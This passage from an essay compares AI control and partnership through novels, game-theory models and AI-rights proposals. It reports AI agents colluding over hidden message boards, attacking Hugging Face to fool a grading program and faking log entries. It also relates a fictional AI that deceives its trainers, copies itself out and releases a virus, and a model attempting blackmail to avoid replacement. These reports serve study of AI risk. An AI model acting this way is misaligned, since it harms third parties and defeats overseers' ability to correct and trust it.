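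Chiang is unusual in not giving his AI the good character that a happy ending would need. On the last pages of the novella, Ana imagines Jax as an adult with a job, friends, and someone he is willing to make sacrifices for. Then she reminds herself that he may not be capable of any of this, and tells him to do his homework.

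## Letting the machine rule, or never building it

Derek finds it hard to let a digient decide even what it should enjoy. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the last story in *I, Robot*, people let computers run the world economy, and hardly anyone minds.

### The steel surplus

By 2052, four computers known as the Machines each plan the economy of one region of the world, and they have ended war and famine. Engineers can no longer check their work, because the designers used one robot brain to help calculate a more complicated one and repeated the process through ten steps. Lately, small things have gone wrong. World Steel has made too much steel, a canal in Mexico is two months late, and a Spanish mercury mine is producing less than it should. Deseret News (2026) describes the Machines as starting to glitch, and Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, at first worries about the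 same thing. When he has his staff ask a Machine about the steel, it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation."

Byerley discovers that men involved in these failures belong to the Society for Humanity, a group of powerful people who dislike taking instructions from machines. He decides that they must be ignoring the Machines' advice to discredit the Machines, and plans to outlaw the Society. Susan Calvin, an elderly robot psychologist, tells him he is wrong, because when a manager disobeys, his Machine treats the disobedience as one more fact about the economy and allows for it in its next answer.

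Suppose the world needs 100 tons of steel and a director always makes 10% more than the Machine recommends (the figures are illustrative). If the Machine can predict this, it can recommend about 91 tons to get 100. Or it can recommend 100 and let him make 110, so that he has to explain the surplus to his shareholders. Calvin thinks the Machines have been letting the Society's members fail in roughly this way.

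Her explanation starts from the First Law, which for the Machines forbids harm to humanity as a whole because they work for everybody. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and nothing would disrupt the economy more than the loss of the Machines. They therefore have to protect themselves for humanity's sake, which they do by gently moving their enemies out of important jobs. An engineer named Vrasayana loses his iodine plant to a more efficient competitor that his Machine never warned him about, then takes a lesser job at the competitor's plant. The Machines won't explain any of this because doing so would hurt people's pride, which would also be a harm.

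The Machines don't need missiles to get their way, as Colossus did, because everyone has come to depend on their advice. Byerley calls this horrible, but Calvin replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!" She argues that humanity never had a say in its own future, since it was always at the mercy of the weather, the fortunes of war, and economic forces that nobody understood. In her view, the Machines now understand those forces and want people to be well.

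Calvin's argument is better than it first appears, because few people in history have had much influence over whether they would live through a famine or a war. But droughts don't adapt when people dig wells, and people have gradually gained some control over the forces she lists. They could never gain any over a Machine that anticipates every attempt.

Nobody can test her theory either, because she can explain both a healthy economy and a late canal as the result of the Machines' wise guidance. A Machine with a fault or a concealed goal could cause the same delays and give the same answer about the steel. Calvin admits that she is guessing. She also says the Machines may know that humanity would be happier as a smaller population of farmers, or in a rigid caste system, and may be leading it there without telling anyone. Byerley is the only official in the story who is alarmed, and an earlier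 story in the book leaves open whether he is a robot.

### Passengers, pets and parasites

The Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels govern much more openly. They run a civilisation of about thirty trillion people who live without money, can switch off pain, and survive for three or four centuries. Most live on Orbitals, rings millions of kilometres across, each usually looked after by a single AI. Banks (1994) wrote in his essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* that the starships don't need their human crews, whose status is "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

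The passengers have a lot of freedom. According to Banks, nothing in the Culture is compulsory, and manners take the place of laws. Someone who behaves badly stops getting invited to parties. A murderer gets an offer of treatment and a slap-drone, a machine that follows him for life to make sure he doesn't kill again. Anyone who dislikes the Culture can leave, but without its technology. Its diplomatic service, Contact, monitors people who leave in case they try to set themselves up as gods on a less advanced planet.

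The Culture also has elections of a sort. Anybody can propose a referendum on anything, and every human and machine it affects has one vote. But a machine, such as the Hub AI at the centre of an Orbital, usually carries out the decision, while humans take turns as liaison officers. On a ship, passengers might vote for more parkland or a detour to watch a supernova, and Banks says even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen".

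Earlier in the essay, Banks defends planned economies but says that the real ones failed to give ordinary citizens a "continual, intimate and decisive" part in choosing the goals. The Culture's citizens can take part as much as they like, though their part doesn't seem decisive. They did once vote on whether to go to war with a species called the Idirans, and ships and habitats that opposed the war broke away. That was a serious choice, but the voters would have depended on the Minds to tell them what the Idirans were doing, and then to win the war. Jacobs (2009) writes in *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* that the Minds govern the worlds where the citizens live, and that this liberal utopia has dark places.

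One of them is in *The Player of Games* (1988). Gurgeh, a bored master of board games, lets a drone talk him into cheating, and the drone then blackmails him. To escape the scandal, he accepts an invitation from Contact to travel to a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through a vast game. He plays so well that the empire collapses, which is what Contact wanted. The last page reveals that the blackmailer went with him in disguise and is the book's narrator. Nobody forced Gurgeh to go, but the machines arranged matters so that he would. The result is probably good for the empire's subjects, just as Vrasayana's removal was probably good for the iodine supply.

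Banks had already made an enemy of the Minds the protagonist of *Consider Phlebas* (1987). Horza fights for the Idirans because he thinks living creatures shouldn't submit to machines. According to Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011), his prejudices wear away until he realises he has been on the wrong side. The Idirans are religious conquerors and bad allies, but Horza could still be right that the Culture's humans no longer run it.

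A defender of the Culture can say that its citizens have given up very little. A voter in a country of fifty million people almost never decides an election, and must spend most of the week doing what an employer wants. In the Culture, she would lose her tiny share in government and gain nearly complete power over her own life. Many people would accept that exchange, and it would be patronising to tell them they had misunderstood freedom.

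The reply works less well for the citizens as a group. Thirty trillion people couldn't remove the Minds the way fifty million voters can remove a government. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. The Minds' kindness answers any complaint about how they treat people, but people would have no remedy if it stopped. Such a remedy would be worth having unless people could be certain that the kindness would last.

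Banks gives some reasons to expect it to last. The Culture's AIs design new ones to want to live and understand things, and to enjoy thinking. One that turns out badly can choose between redesign, a smaller role and exile. He thinks such minds would find it boring to fill the universe with copies of themselves, because they would have nothing left to discover. But only a curious machine would be bored, and Bostrom's paperclip maker isn't curious. Each generation of Minds can keep the next one good only if the first was good, and Banks says just that the Culture's beginnings were troubled and too complicated to describe.

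Brendan Nugent's *The Sentient Ones* (2025) has a much crueler guardian. In the Britain of 2070, AI has saved people from the worst of climate change and now punishes them with amputations and lifelong solitary confinement. Cliftop Publishing's *AI and the price of salvation* (2026), a promotional piece for the novel, sums up the machines' reasoning in a list that puts stability above liberty and compliance above consent. Machine rule in Asimov and Banks is harder to object to because their machines hurt almost nobody.

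### A computer with better things to do

Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) is about a superior mind that doesn't want to govern anyone. The American military builds a series of ever more intelligent computers to plan its wars, but the fourteenth, GOLEM, isn't interested in war. It ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where it lectures on subjects such as the defects of human beings.

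Lem includes a page of advice for visitors to these lectures, *Instructions (for persons participating for the first time in conversations with GOLEM)*. They have to agree on the topic with GOLEM four weeks in advance, but it may change the topic, ignore their questions or end the session without saying why. Lights above the moderator's seat show what fraction of GOLEM is paying attention, usually between a hundredth and a tenth. According to the instructions, visitors shouldn't take this personally, because GOLEM has no personality and cares about the truth, not about humiliating anybody.

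Lem explains on his official website that he had come to think a brain could exist without a character, and that GOLEM would find having a character a constraint. GOLEM eventually leaves humanity, a departure Lem recommends taking with tongue in cheek. He didn't share GOLEM's opinion that people should give up being human to become more intelligent.

To the army, GOLEM is a very expensive failure of control. Nobody gets hurt, because it only wants to think and MIT can supply the electricity. If thinking better required a thousand power stations, GOLEM's lack of interest in people would become dangerous, because it would have no reason to leave them any power. Its builders didn't choose what it would care about and couldn't have known in advance. For anyone who finds that risk unacceptable and doesn't trust guardians or off switches, the only remaining option is never to build such a machine.

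### The washerwomen's mangle

In Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon*, the people of an imaginary country called Erewhon gave up advanced machines about four centuries before the narrator arrives. A professor had written a book proving that machines would one day replace humanity, and it persuaded the country to destroy every machine less than 271 years old. The people still take the ban so seriously that they imprison the narrator when they find his watch.

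Butler wrote the professor's argument first. In the preface to a revised edition of *Erewhon* (1872), he recalls that the earliest part of the novel was "Darwin among the Machines", an article he published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared.

The professor points out that the earth was once a hot ball with nothing conscious on it, and that nobody watching would have expected minds to appear there. People therefore can't rule out a new kind of mind just because no present machine has one. Machines have also improved far more in a few centuries than animals have in millions of years. He answers the objection that machines can't reproduce by noting that red clover can't either without bees to pollinate it, and that people help machines reproduce in the same way. Thousands of people already spend their lives shovelling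 coal into engines, so he wonders whether people are serving the machines.

He fears how fast machines are changing, rather than any machine that exists now, and he thinks people will slip into bondage too gradually to notice. The machines would probably treat them well, as people treat useful animals, and he expects some people to be content with this. He would rather destroy the newest machines while it is still possible. He can't recommend destroying all of them, because he calculates that people without even a knife or clothes would be extinct in six weeks.

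Butler surrounds this with jokes. Erewhonians punish people for catching colds and send sympathetic visitors to embezzlers. They settle on the figure of 271 years after a long quarrel over a mangle, a machine for wringing out laundry, which they finally decide is dangerous. Before they turned against their machines, one sage had convinced them that eating animals was wrong, and another that the same reasoning applied to vegetables. The Erewhonians will follow any clever argument until it makes their lives impossible. Butler also wrote them a reply to the professor, in which machines are extra limbs that people carry outside their bodies. Butler says that some of the book's later pages on machines came from a second newspaper article, written from a different point of view.

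*Erewhon* mostly satirizes the Erewhonians, so it should not be read as a plea for a ban. Its point about how fast machines develop is still a good one. A society that waits for proof that machines are dangerous may find that it already depends on them, while one that acts early has to decide whether to ban even simple machines, such as the mangles used for laundry.

### What replaced the computers in Dune

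In *Dune*, Herbert calls the ancient war on computers the Butlerian Jihad, which readers usually take as a reference to Butler. Its chief commandment is "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." A member of the Bene Gesserit, an order of women with extraordinary mental training, tells the young hero, Paul Atreides, what led to the war. People had handed their thinking over to machines, hoping this would free them, and other people who owned machines then enslaved them. The original novel's complaint is therefore much like the one in *Carbon Zero*, that the wrong people were in charge. Herbert's son and Kevin J. Anderson added the robot overlords later, in prequels.

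People in *Dune* still have to do the work that computers once did. Mentats, who are trained in schools to calculate and analyse, advise the noble families. The Spacing Guild's navigators use a drug called spice to see a safe path between the stars. The Bene Gesserit handle politics, mainly through manipulation.

All of these are human, but it is still hard to make a powerful mind do what one wants. Doctors of the Suk school undergo conditioning that is supposed to prevent them from harming their patients, so the richest families trust them completely. The Harkonnens, enemies of Paul's family, take one doctor's wife prisoner, and he betrays Paul's father. The Harkonnens also capture the family's Mentat, Hawat, secretly poison him, and keep him working for them by putting the antidote in his food. He still produces excellent analysis, partly because they have given him false information about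 who the traitor was.

A human adviser is at least limited. Hawat can't copy himself or think a million times faster than his employers, and when the doctor's conditioning fails, the failure is confined to one house. But without thinking machines, everything depends on a few trained people and a drug from a single planet. Whoever can destroy that drug, the spice, can end travel between the stars, and Paul wins the throne by threatening to destroy it. By then, the emperor and the noble families have kept ordinary people in feudal obedience for thousands of years. Herbert doesn't claim that the ban caused feudalism, but people clearly remained unfree after escaping the owners of machines.

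### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue for a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book isn't a novel, but its middle third tells the story of an AI called Sable. They argue that companies grow AI systems by training and don't design them in detail, so the companies can't know what a system will end up wanting. They conclude that if a system is much more intelligent than people and wants something even slightly different from what they want, people will be in its way.

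Galvanic, an invented company, has built an AI called Sable that gets better at a problem the more computers it runs on. One night, the company gives it 200,000 chips and some famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Sable doesn't think in English, and the longer it thinks, the less its training to be harmless applies to its thoughts. It realises that it has aims of its own, odd by-products of training, which it could pursue better if people weren't in control. It feels no hatred, but it arranges its work so that its new plans will survive when Galvanic trains it further on the results.

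Galvanic then sells access to Sable, and thousands of Sable's copies end up running inside other companies. Sable steals a copy of itself, hides on rented computers, obtains money online and pays or deceives people into working for it. It could try to build a more intelligent AI, but it isn't sure that its successor would share its goals. Sable therefore has an alignment problem too, and a stronger motive than Victor Frankenstein had to take it seriously. In the meantime, it needs people to keep the electricity on.

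To get more computers and fewer rivals, Sable releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. Governments turn to AI to design the treatments and give it all the chips and robots they can, and machines replace the workers who die. Eventually Sable works out how to improve itself safely, and by then it no longer needs anyone. The factories it builds use up the earth, and the survivors die as a side effect.

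Yudkowsky and Soares say they are confident only about how this scenario ends, and that the real course of events would be different and probably stranger. They compare it to a beginner's chess game against a strong program, in which the beginner can't predict any of the moves but can safely predict losing.

That is the right way to use such a story, so the details matter very little. If the plot has ten steps and each is 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole plot is about 11 per cent likely. A critic who finds a hole in the virus episode hasn't refuted the argument, because there may be hundreds of other routes, and a reader who finds Sable convincing has learned only that one route is imaginable. The chess comparison also assumes part of what they need to prove, since people build a chess program to beat its opponent.

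Jeremy Williams (2026), in *Book review*, found the book engaging but doubts that part. He thinks consuming everything may be the default of American capitalism and asks why a superintelligence would share it. Banks, whose Minds are easily bored, might have agreed. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a machine needn't value consumption for its own sake, because more matter and energy would help with almost any aim. Their answer is a reason to worry about most possible aims, but it leaves room for a machine like GOLEM, which might be content with what it has.

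In her 2025 review, *More Was Possible*, *Asterisk* editor Clara Collier objects that the case depends on a sudden leap in ability like Sable's, an assumption the book doesn't do enough to defend. If systems improve gradually, she argues, researchers can study ones that are nearly as capable as the dangerous one and learn from their failures. Yudkowsky and Soares compare launching an AI to sending a probe into space, where engineers can't fix what they got wrong. They argue that even if progress is gradual, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and methods that worked on weaker systems may fail on it.

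Collier's objection is a stronger argument against their certainty than against their worry. Researchers who can practise on a hundred nearly dangerous systems have a better chance than Galvanic had in one night. But the practice may mislead them, as it could have misled researchers working with Langosco's program.

### Enforcing a ban

A ban on building a superintelligence fails if even one builder breaks it, so promises aren't enough. Suppose twenty companies and governments could build one, and each has a 95 per cent chance of holding back for a decade. The chance that all of them hold back is only about 36 per cent. If inspections and threats raise each one's chance to 99.5 per cent, the chance that all twenty hold back rises to about 90 per cent. These figures are invented, and the twenty wouldn't really decide independently.

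Yudkowsky and Soares propose an international treaty under which nobody could own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without supervision. It would also forbid research into more efficient AI, and governments would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre, by bombing it if necessary. Given this detail, Williams isn't quite fair to complain that they lose their confidence when they have to suggest how to curtail research. But they offer much less on how rivals who distrust one another would come to sign the treaty, or what would happen if the data centre belonged to a country with nuclear weapons.

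Butler's Erewhonians enforced their ban through a civil war that killed half the population, and the winners then wiped out the machines' remaining supporters. In *Dune* the ban has lasted ten thousand years, partly because it is a religious commandment and partly because the Guild and the Mentats would lose their business if computers came back. Even so, two planets, Ix and Richese, escaped the worst of the Jihad and are still known for their machines. In *Heretics of Dune* (1984), Ix sells a device that can steer a ship between the stars, which ends the Guild's monopoly.

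A treaty on chips needn't be as bloody as Erewhon's war or last as long as Herbert's commandment. Advanced chips come from very few factories, and inspectors can find a data centre more easily than a watch. The treaty would delay whatever medicines a well-behaved superintelligence might have discovered, which would harm people who are ill now. The delay is obviously worth accepting if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, but it may not be if the danger is closer to one in a thousand.

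They hope that a pause would leave time to make people more intelligent, so that someone could solve the alignment problem properly. The Bene Gesserit have a similar plan. For generations they have arranged marriages to breed a man with superhuman mental powers, whom they intend to control. They order Paul's mother to bear a daughter, but she has Paul instead. He turns out to be the man they wanted, born a generation too early, and he doesn't obey them. In the sequel, *Dune Messiah* (1969), he estimates that the wars fought in his name have killed sixty-one billion people.

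## Where control and partnership part

In *Dune*, the Bene Gesserit chose Paul's ancestors, and his mother trained him in their methods from childhood, but neither his breeding nor his upbringing made him obedient. People who want to control machines and people who want to be their partners disagree about whether a machine's values come mainly from its design or from how people treat it. They also disagree about whether a machine that behaves well while it is weak will still behave well once it is strong, and whether people can learn to trust it gradually.

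### Treatment or design

In stories that favour partnership, the machine's behaviour usually depends more on how people treat it. Frankenstein's creature turns violent after Victor abandons him, and Spartacus learns to fight because Dyer's team keeps attacking it. In stories that favour control, the machine would be dangerous whoever looked after it. Nobody has wronged Sable, and the humanoids would take away people's cigarettes however well people treated them.

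A robot that revolts because it is enslaved and a robot that does harm because it was rewarded for the wrong things call for opposite remedies. A fair deal may keep a machine from forming a grievance, but it won't repair a bad design, and if the design is bad, giving up the off switch as a sign of good faith would be a terrible mistake.

Dyer's experiment couldn't show whether Spartacus fought back because of how it was treated or how it was designed. He would have needed two more stations, one with an identical system that nobody attacked and one with a system that came under the same attacks but lacked Spartacus's drive to survive. Treatment would matter if the first system stayed peaceful, and design would matter if the second never fought back. Both could well happen, since a threat to switch a machine off can only provoke a machine that wants to stay on.

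With today's AI systems, it is harder to separate how a model is made from how it is treated, because training is both. But researchers can still change a finished model's situation without changing the model. Anthropic's model Claude attempted blackmail in a test where it was about to be replaced. If the same model behaves well when nobody threatens to replace it, the threat helped cause the blackmail, though a model with different training might have accepted the news calmly.

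### Good conduct and growing power

Colonel Hume wants to destroy Webmind while it is still weak, because he thinks its good behaviour so far doesn't show how it will act later. A small calculation with illustrative figures shows when he would be right.

Suppose an AI gains an amount c in each period that it cooperates with people. It discounts the future by a factor δ, so with δ = 0.9 a gain in the next period is worth 90 per cent of the same gain now. The AI could instead try to seize a prize worth V. It succeeds with probability p, and if it fails it gets nothing, now or later. Cooperating for ever is worth c + δc + δ²c and so on, which adds up to c/(1 − δ). The AI therefore keeps the bargain as long as

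c/(1 − δ) ≥ pV.

With c = 1, δ = 0.9 and V = 100, cooperation is worth 10 and an attempt to seize the prize is worth 100p, so the bargain fails once p exceeds 0.1. An AI that is a reliable partner when its chance of success is 9 per cent attacks when that chance rises to 11 per cent, although its goals haven't changed.

A thousand periods of good conduct with p below 0.1 would therefore show very little about what this AI will do at 0.2. Murderbot's four years of good conduct count for more, because it could have killed its clients at almost any time. The value of good conduct as evidence depends on how good the machine's chances to misbehave were, and people may not know this if the machine is better than they are at spotting them.

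How the owner treats the AI affects this calculation even if the AI's goals come entirely from its design. An AI that expects its owner to replace it soon has less reason to care about later periods. HARLIE's directors put him in roughly this position. If expecting replacement lowers δ to 0.5, cooperation is worth only 2, and the bargain fails once p exceeds 0.02.

So far the AI has cared only about its own gains. Suppose people would lose 1,000 if it seized the prize, and it counts each unit of their loss as 0.05 of a unit of its own. The prize is now worth 100 − 50 = 50 to it, and p has to exceed 0.2 before it breaks the bargain. If it counts each unit of their loss as 0.09, the prize is worth only 10, and it keeps the bargain even if it is certain to succeed. A little concern for people is enough when the harm to them is much larger than the AI's gain.

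Ana hopes Jax will be loyal like a friend, who may stay loyal whatever the odds, rather than like a trader, who stays loyal only while he gains nothing by betrayal. Unfortunately, when p is below 0.1, the friend and the trader behave identically.

Concern for people helps only if the AI also understands what they would count as a loss. Otherwise it can make things worse. The humanoids care a great deal about people and think people are better off under their rule. If an AI believes that its rule would benefit people by 1,000 and gives that benefit a weight of 0.05, the prize is worth 150 and the bargain fails once p exceeds about 0.07. It would then take over sooner than an AI that cared only about itself.

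Even a machine that cares about people in the right way may have successors that don't. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) treats AI systems as competing lineages, which multiply partly according to how people respond to them. If an aligned lineage makes people better off through good work, its rivals share the benefit, so good work alone doesn't help the aligned lineage spread. People also have to favour that lineage, as Blue Gamma did when it bred only from lovable digients. They may lose that power as they lose control over which machines get copied.

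### Trust in steps

People usually build trust by starting small. Mannie sorts jokes with Mike before he plans a revolution with him. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain starts with Safer-1, whose thoughts its researchers can read, and works up to a superintelligence. This method works only if each step reveals something about the next one and people can survive a betrayal at any step.

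The illustration shows why both are hard to arrange. While p stays below 0.1, each step is safe but doesn't distinguish a friend from a trader. Only a step on which a trader would attack can do that. People could try to make cooperation more valuable as the machine grows stronger, but if p rises to 0.5, c has to rise from 1 to 5 to keep the bargain going.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law could make cooperation worth that much. They start from the fact that an AI is now its owner's property. A company will want to replace an AI that shares 40 per cent of its goals with one that shares 80 per cent. An AI that foresees this has a reason to prevent it, and it will expect governments to side with the company.

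They illustrate the conflict with figures they describe as schematic. If people and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, since 5,000 is more than 3,000 and 1,000 is more than nothing. So both attack, and both end up worse off than if they had left each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects its owner to delete it.

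A law against deleting AIs would have spared HARLIE his sales pitch, but Salib and Goldstein think it would be too fragile. The owner could still make the AI work every hour of the day. In their example, this arrangement gives the AI a payoff of 1,500 and people 3,500, so the AI would rather obey than fight for 1,000. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI more than 1,000 of the 3,999 to keep it from fighting. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone, and if they left it alone, it would attack. People would also have a standing reason to repeal the law, because it would give AIs only what it took from people.

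Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which companies already have. An AI might then design a vaccine in return for computing time that it could use as it liked. A court could enforce that deal and thousands like it, but not a contract in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other, because no court would be left to hear the case after a breach. If a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to either side and each trade is worth 3, both sides gain more from 1,667 trades than from attacking. Fines would also begin to work, because an AI with property has something to lose.

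Salib and Goldstein's proposal doesn't depend on whether an AI is conscious. Chiang thinks no current system has preferences that anyone needs to respect, but the proposal requires only that an AI behave as though it were pursuing goals. Salib and Goldstein also cite an experiment in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The result is encouraging, but the comparison is limited because an AI, unlike a human investor, could make many copies of itself if peace broke down.

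The calculation of 1,667 trades leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more trades, but this is true only if the AI is very patient. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 per trade, an endless series of trades worth 3 each adds up to only 30. The total passes 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AI that traded once a day would then have to value a gain a year away at about 80 per cent of the same gain today, which is not unreasonable if it expects to still exist in a year. An AI that traded once a year would have to value next year's gain almost as much as today's.

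Trade doesn't remove the danger of panic either. Once the trades are worth more than 5,000, peace is the best outcome for both sides. But a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by waiting. Even with a profitable trade agreement, the leaders in *Colossus* might still have cut the link when they became frightened of their computer.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful AIs, which need something from people and take a risk by fighting them. This group can include AIs that are better than people at every job. Suppose an AI can design ten vaccines or fold a hundred shirts in an hour, while a person can fold only twenty shirts and can't design vaccines. In each hour the AI spends folding, it could have designed ten vaccines, so it gains by paying people to fold. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it could keep people useful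 long after machines have overtaken them at everything.

Partnership doesn't guarantee that people will earn enough to live on. If the AI can build a laundry robot for less than it costs to feed a person, it has no reason to hire the person, and it may want the land that grows the food. Salib and Goldstein accept that once resources have changed hands and human labour is worth nothing to AIs, their argument fails and seizing everything becomes the AIs' best strategy again. Sable, for example, pays people while it needs them to keep the electricity on, but stops needing them when it has robots.

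*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) finds that current AI development doesn't meet the conditions for cooperation. Developers can't see what an AI is trying to achieve, the AI has no reason to believe that people are looking after its interests, and it can do nothing about people who cheat it. The right to sue would give the AI a remedy against cheating, but it would do less to ease the AI's doubts and wouldn't help a developer tell Jax from Agent-4.

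Some proposals would give AIs more protection than this. *Against Coercion* (2026) would make an AI the permanent owner of its weights (the numbers that make up its trained network) and of the computers it needs to exist. It also asks what would stop such an AI from quietly preparing to take over. In the illustration, ownership would raise c, but it might also raise p, because nobody could lawfully touch the machines the AI was using to plan.

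*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes keeping the switch but requiring due process before anyone uses it. An AI might accept this if it expected a fair decision, so the switch would be less likely to provoke it. The scheme depends on people's willingness to pay for it and AIs' willingness to accept limits on their freedom. It would suit a dispute like the one over HARLIE better than an emergency like the one in *Colossus*, where missiles would strike before a hearing could take place.

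### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

None of these arguments can show what a real machine would do if it had a chance to break the rules. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's models had such a chance. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research.

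OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the program that marked the test worked so that they could fool it. This seems to have mattered more to them than stealing the answers. They had already worked out a way to produce the answers, but they believed the marking program would check how they had got them. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have handed in their answers and passed.

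The agents knew that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that the attack was outside its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." While the agents were breaking into a company's servers, another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data because that would manipulate him. METR found only a handful of agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none did.

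Much of this resembles the novels. The agents acted without permission, as Wintermute does, and looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, as Agent-4 does in the follow-up to *AI 2027*. At least 7 per cent of the records that METR examined contained faked entries, though all the faked entries it found were small trials. But the agents were mostly trying to deceive automatic checks. METR found only a few, fairly weak signs that they were trying to fool people, such as harmless-sounding labels on malicious files. Most of these agents seem hardly to have thought about people at all, unlike HAL and Winston, who deceive people they talk to every day.

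The novels also tend to have one machine with one plan, and METR found nothing like that. The agents were copies of two models, mostly an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and many ran for only a few days or less. One agent coordinated hundreds of others, using notes inherited from an earlier agent that was running out of time, but it didn't lead the attack on Hugging Face. Different agents took over that job, and the most important of them all stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down. The TechnoCore is a closer match than Colossus because it has factions, but those factions have wanted the same things for centuries.

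Their short lives fit the bargaining illustration closely. An agent that is about to stop has almost no future to lose, so its δ is close to zero. On the message board, agents recruited others that were nearly out of time for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own results. Some agreed for the sake of the group, and one with plenty of time left decided, "Sacrifice rational." METR saw very little explicit trading of favours. This is a difficulty for Salib and Goldstein, because a contract gives little reason to behave to an agent that will soon be gone and is willing to sacrifice itself for its peers. They might answer that the real party to the contract is the whole group of copies, which does last, but there would then need to be a way to sue the group.

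The break-in gives some support to both sides of the argument about treatment and design. The agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task because of a fault in the test. HAL's trouble also began with orders he couldn't carry out properly. But an honest worker can say that a task is impossible, and these agents knew that theirs was. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they took orders from one another so readily. In a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack a major warning shot. The Effective Altruism Forum republished the post, and a reader there suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task.

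To settle this, researchers would have to give the same models tasks they could do, or an easy way to report a broken one, and see whether the cheating stopped. They would also have to change the training while keeping the broken tasks. METR didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to examine whether such behaviour stems from particular training runs and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause.

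The strongest evidence here on whether good conduct lasts as power grows is how suddenly the agents joined the attack. About a fifth of those on the message board were taking part when one of them confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose to more than nine in ten. Most of these agents had already been trying to cheat, so this doesn't show well-behaved agents turning bad. But someone who had watched them only until the night before would have badly underestimated how many would attack another company once they could. METR didn't examine whether they would have done something worse with a better opportunity. Tests in a sealed simulation could offer agents steadily bigger opportunities and show whether their early conduct predicts their later conduct, provided that they couldn't tell it was a simulation.

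OpenAI's experience in the weeks before the attack bears on whether people can build trust in steps. Agents had also been leaving messages for one another in June, and at the start of July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with a security hole, and replaced the system the agents had been using, which erased their messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were leaving messages again. OpenAI had noticed a fault and made a repair before continuing, as people building trust gradually are supposed to do. But the repair made one kind of misconduct harder without making the agents less inclined to misbehave.

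One failure doesn't prove that the method can't work. Researchers would learn more by following several generations of models, giving each more freedom only after fixing what went wrong with the one before, and checking whether the faults became rarer or just moved elsewhere. More than one company has had this problem. METR refers to an incident report by Britain's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's own hacking tests, and says that other companies' agents have improvised message boards too.

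Someone would also have to read the evidence. The records from July were so long that METR's investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack. The model tended to accept the attackers' own view of what they were doing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they wrote that they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

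## Which framings the genre favours

Few well-known novels have a villain like the group of about 700 short-lived agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face. HAL and Prime Intellect each act alone and follow their own plans. But famous novels are a poor guide to a whole genre because people remember the striking ones, so several groups of researchers have looked at larger samples.

### Four hopes and four fears

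*Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorts what people imagine about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope that machines will let them live much longer (immortality), but fear losing their identity (inhumanity). They hope for a life free of work (ease), but may then become redundant (obsolescence). A machine could satisfy all their desires (gratification), but they might then have no use for one another (alienation). It could also give its owners power over other people (dominance), or turn against them (uprising).

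Cave and Dihal argue that control links the hope and the fear in each pair. The President in *Colossus* wanted dominance but got an uprising because he had given up the means to stop the machine. Sometimes the hope and the fear come true together, as gratification and alienation do in Béchard's *We Are Dreams in the Eternal Machine*.

Of the four fears, only uprising requires a machine to turn on people. The others can come true while the machine does what people asked of it, so they are closer to value misalignment than to revolt. In all four hopes, the machine does something for people and gets nothing back, so partnership has no category of its own. Murderbot, which protects its clients but would rather not talk to them, doesn't fit any of the categories very well.

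The scheme shows the range of themes but not how common each one is. Cave and Dihal paired each hope with a fear, so the equal numbers don't mean that half the works are hopeful. Some of the 300 works are non-fiction, so the scheme isn't based on novels alone.

### A sample of 115 machines

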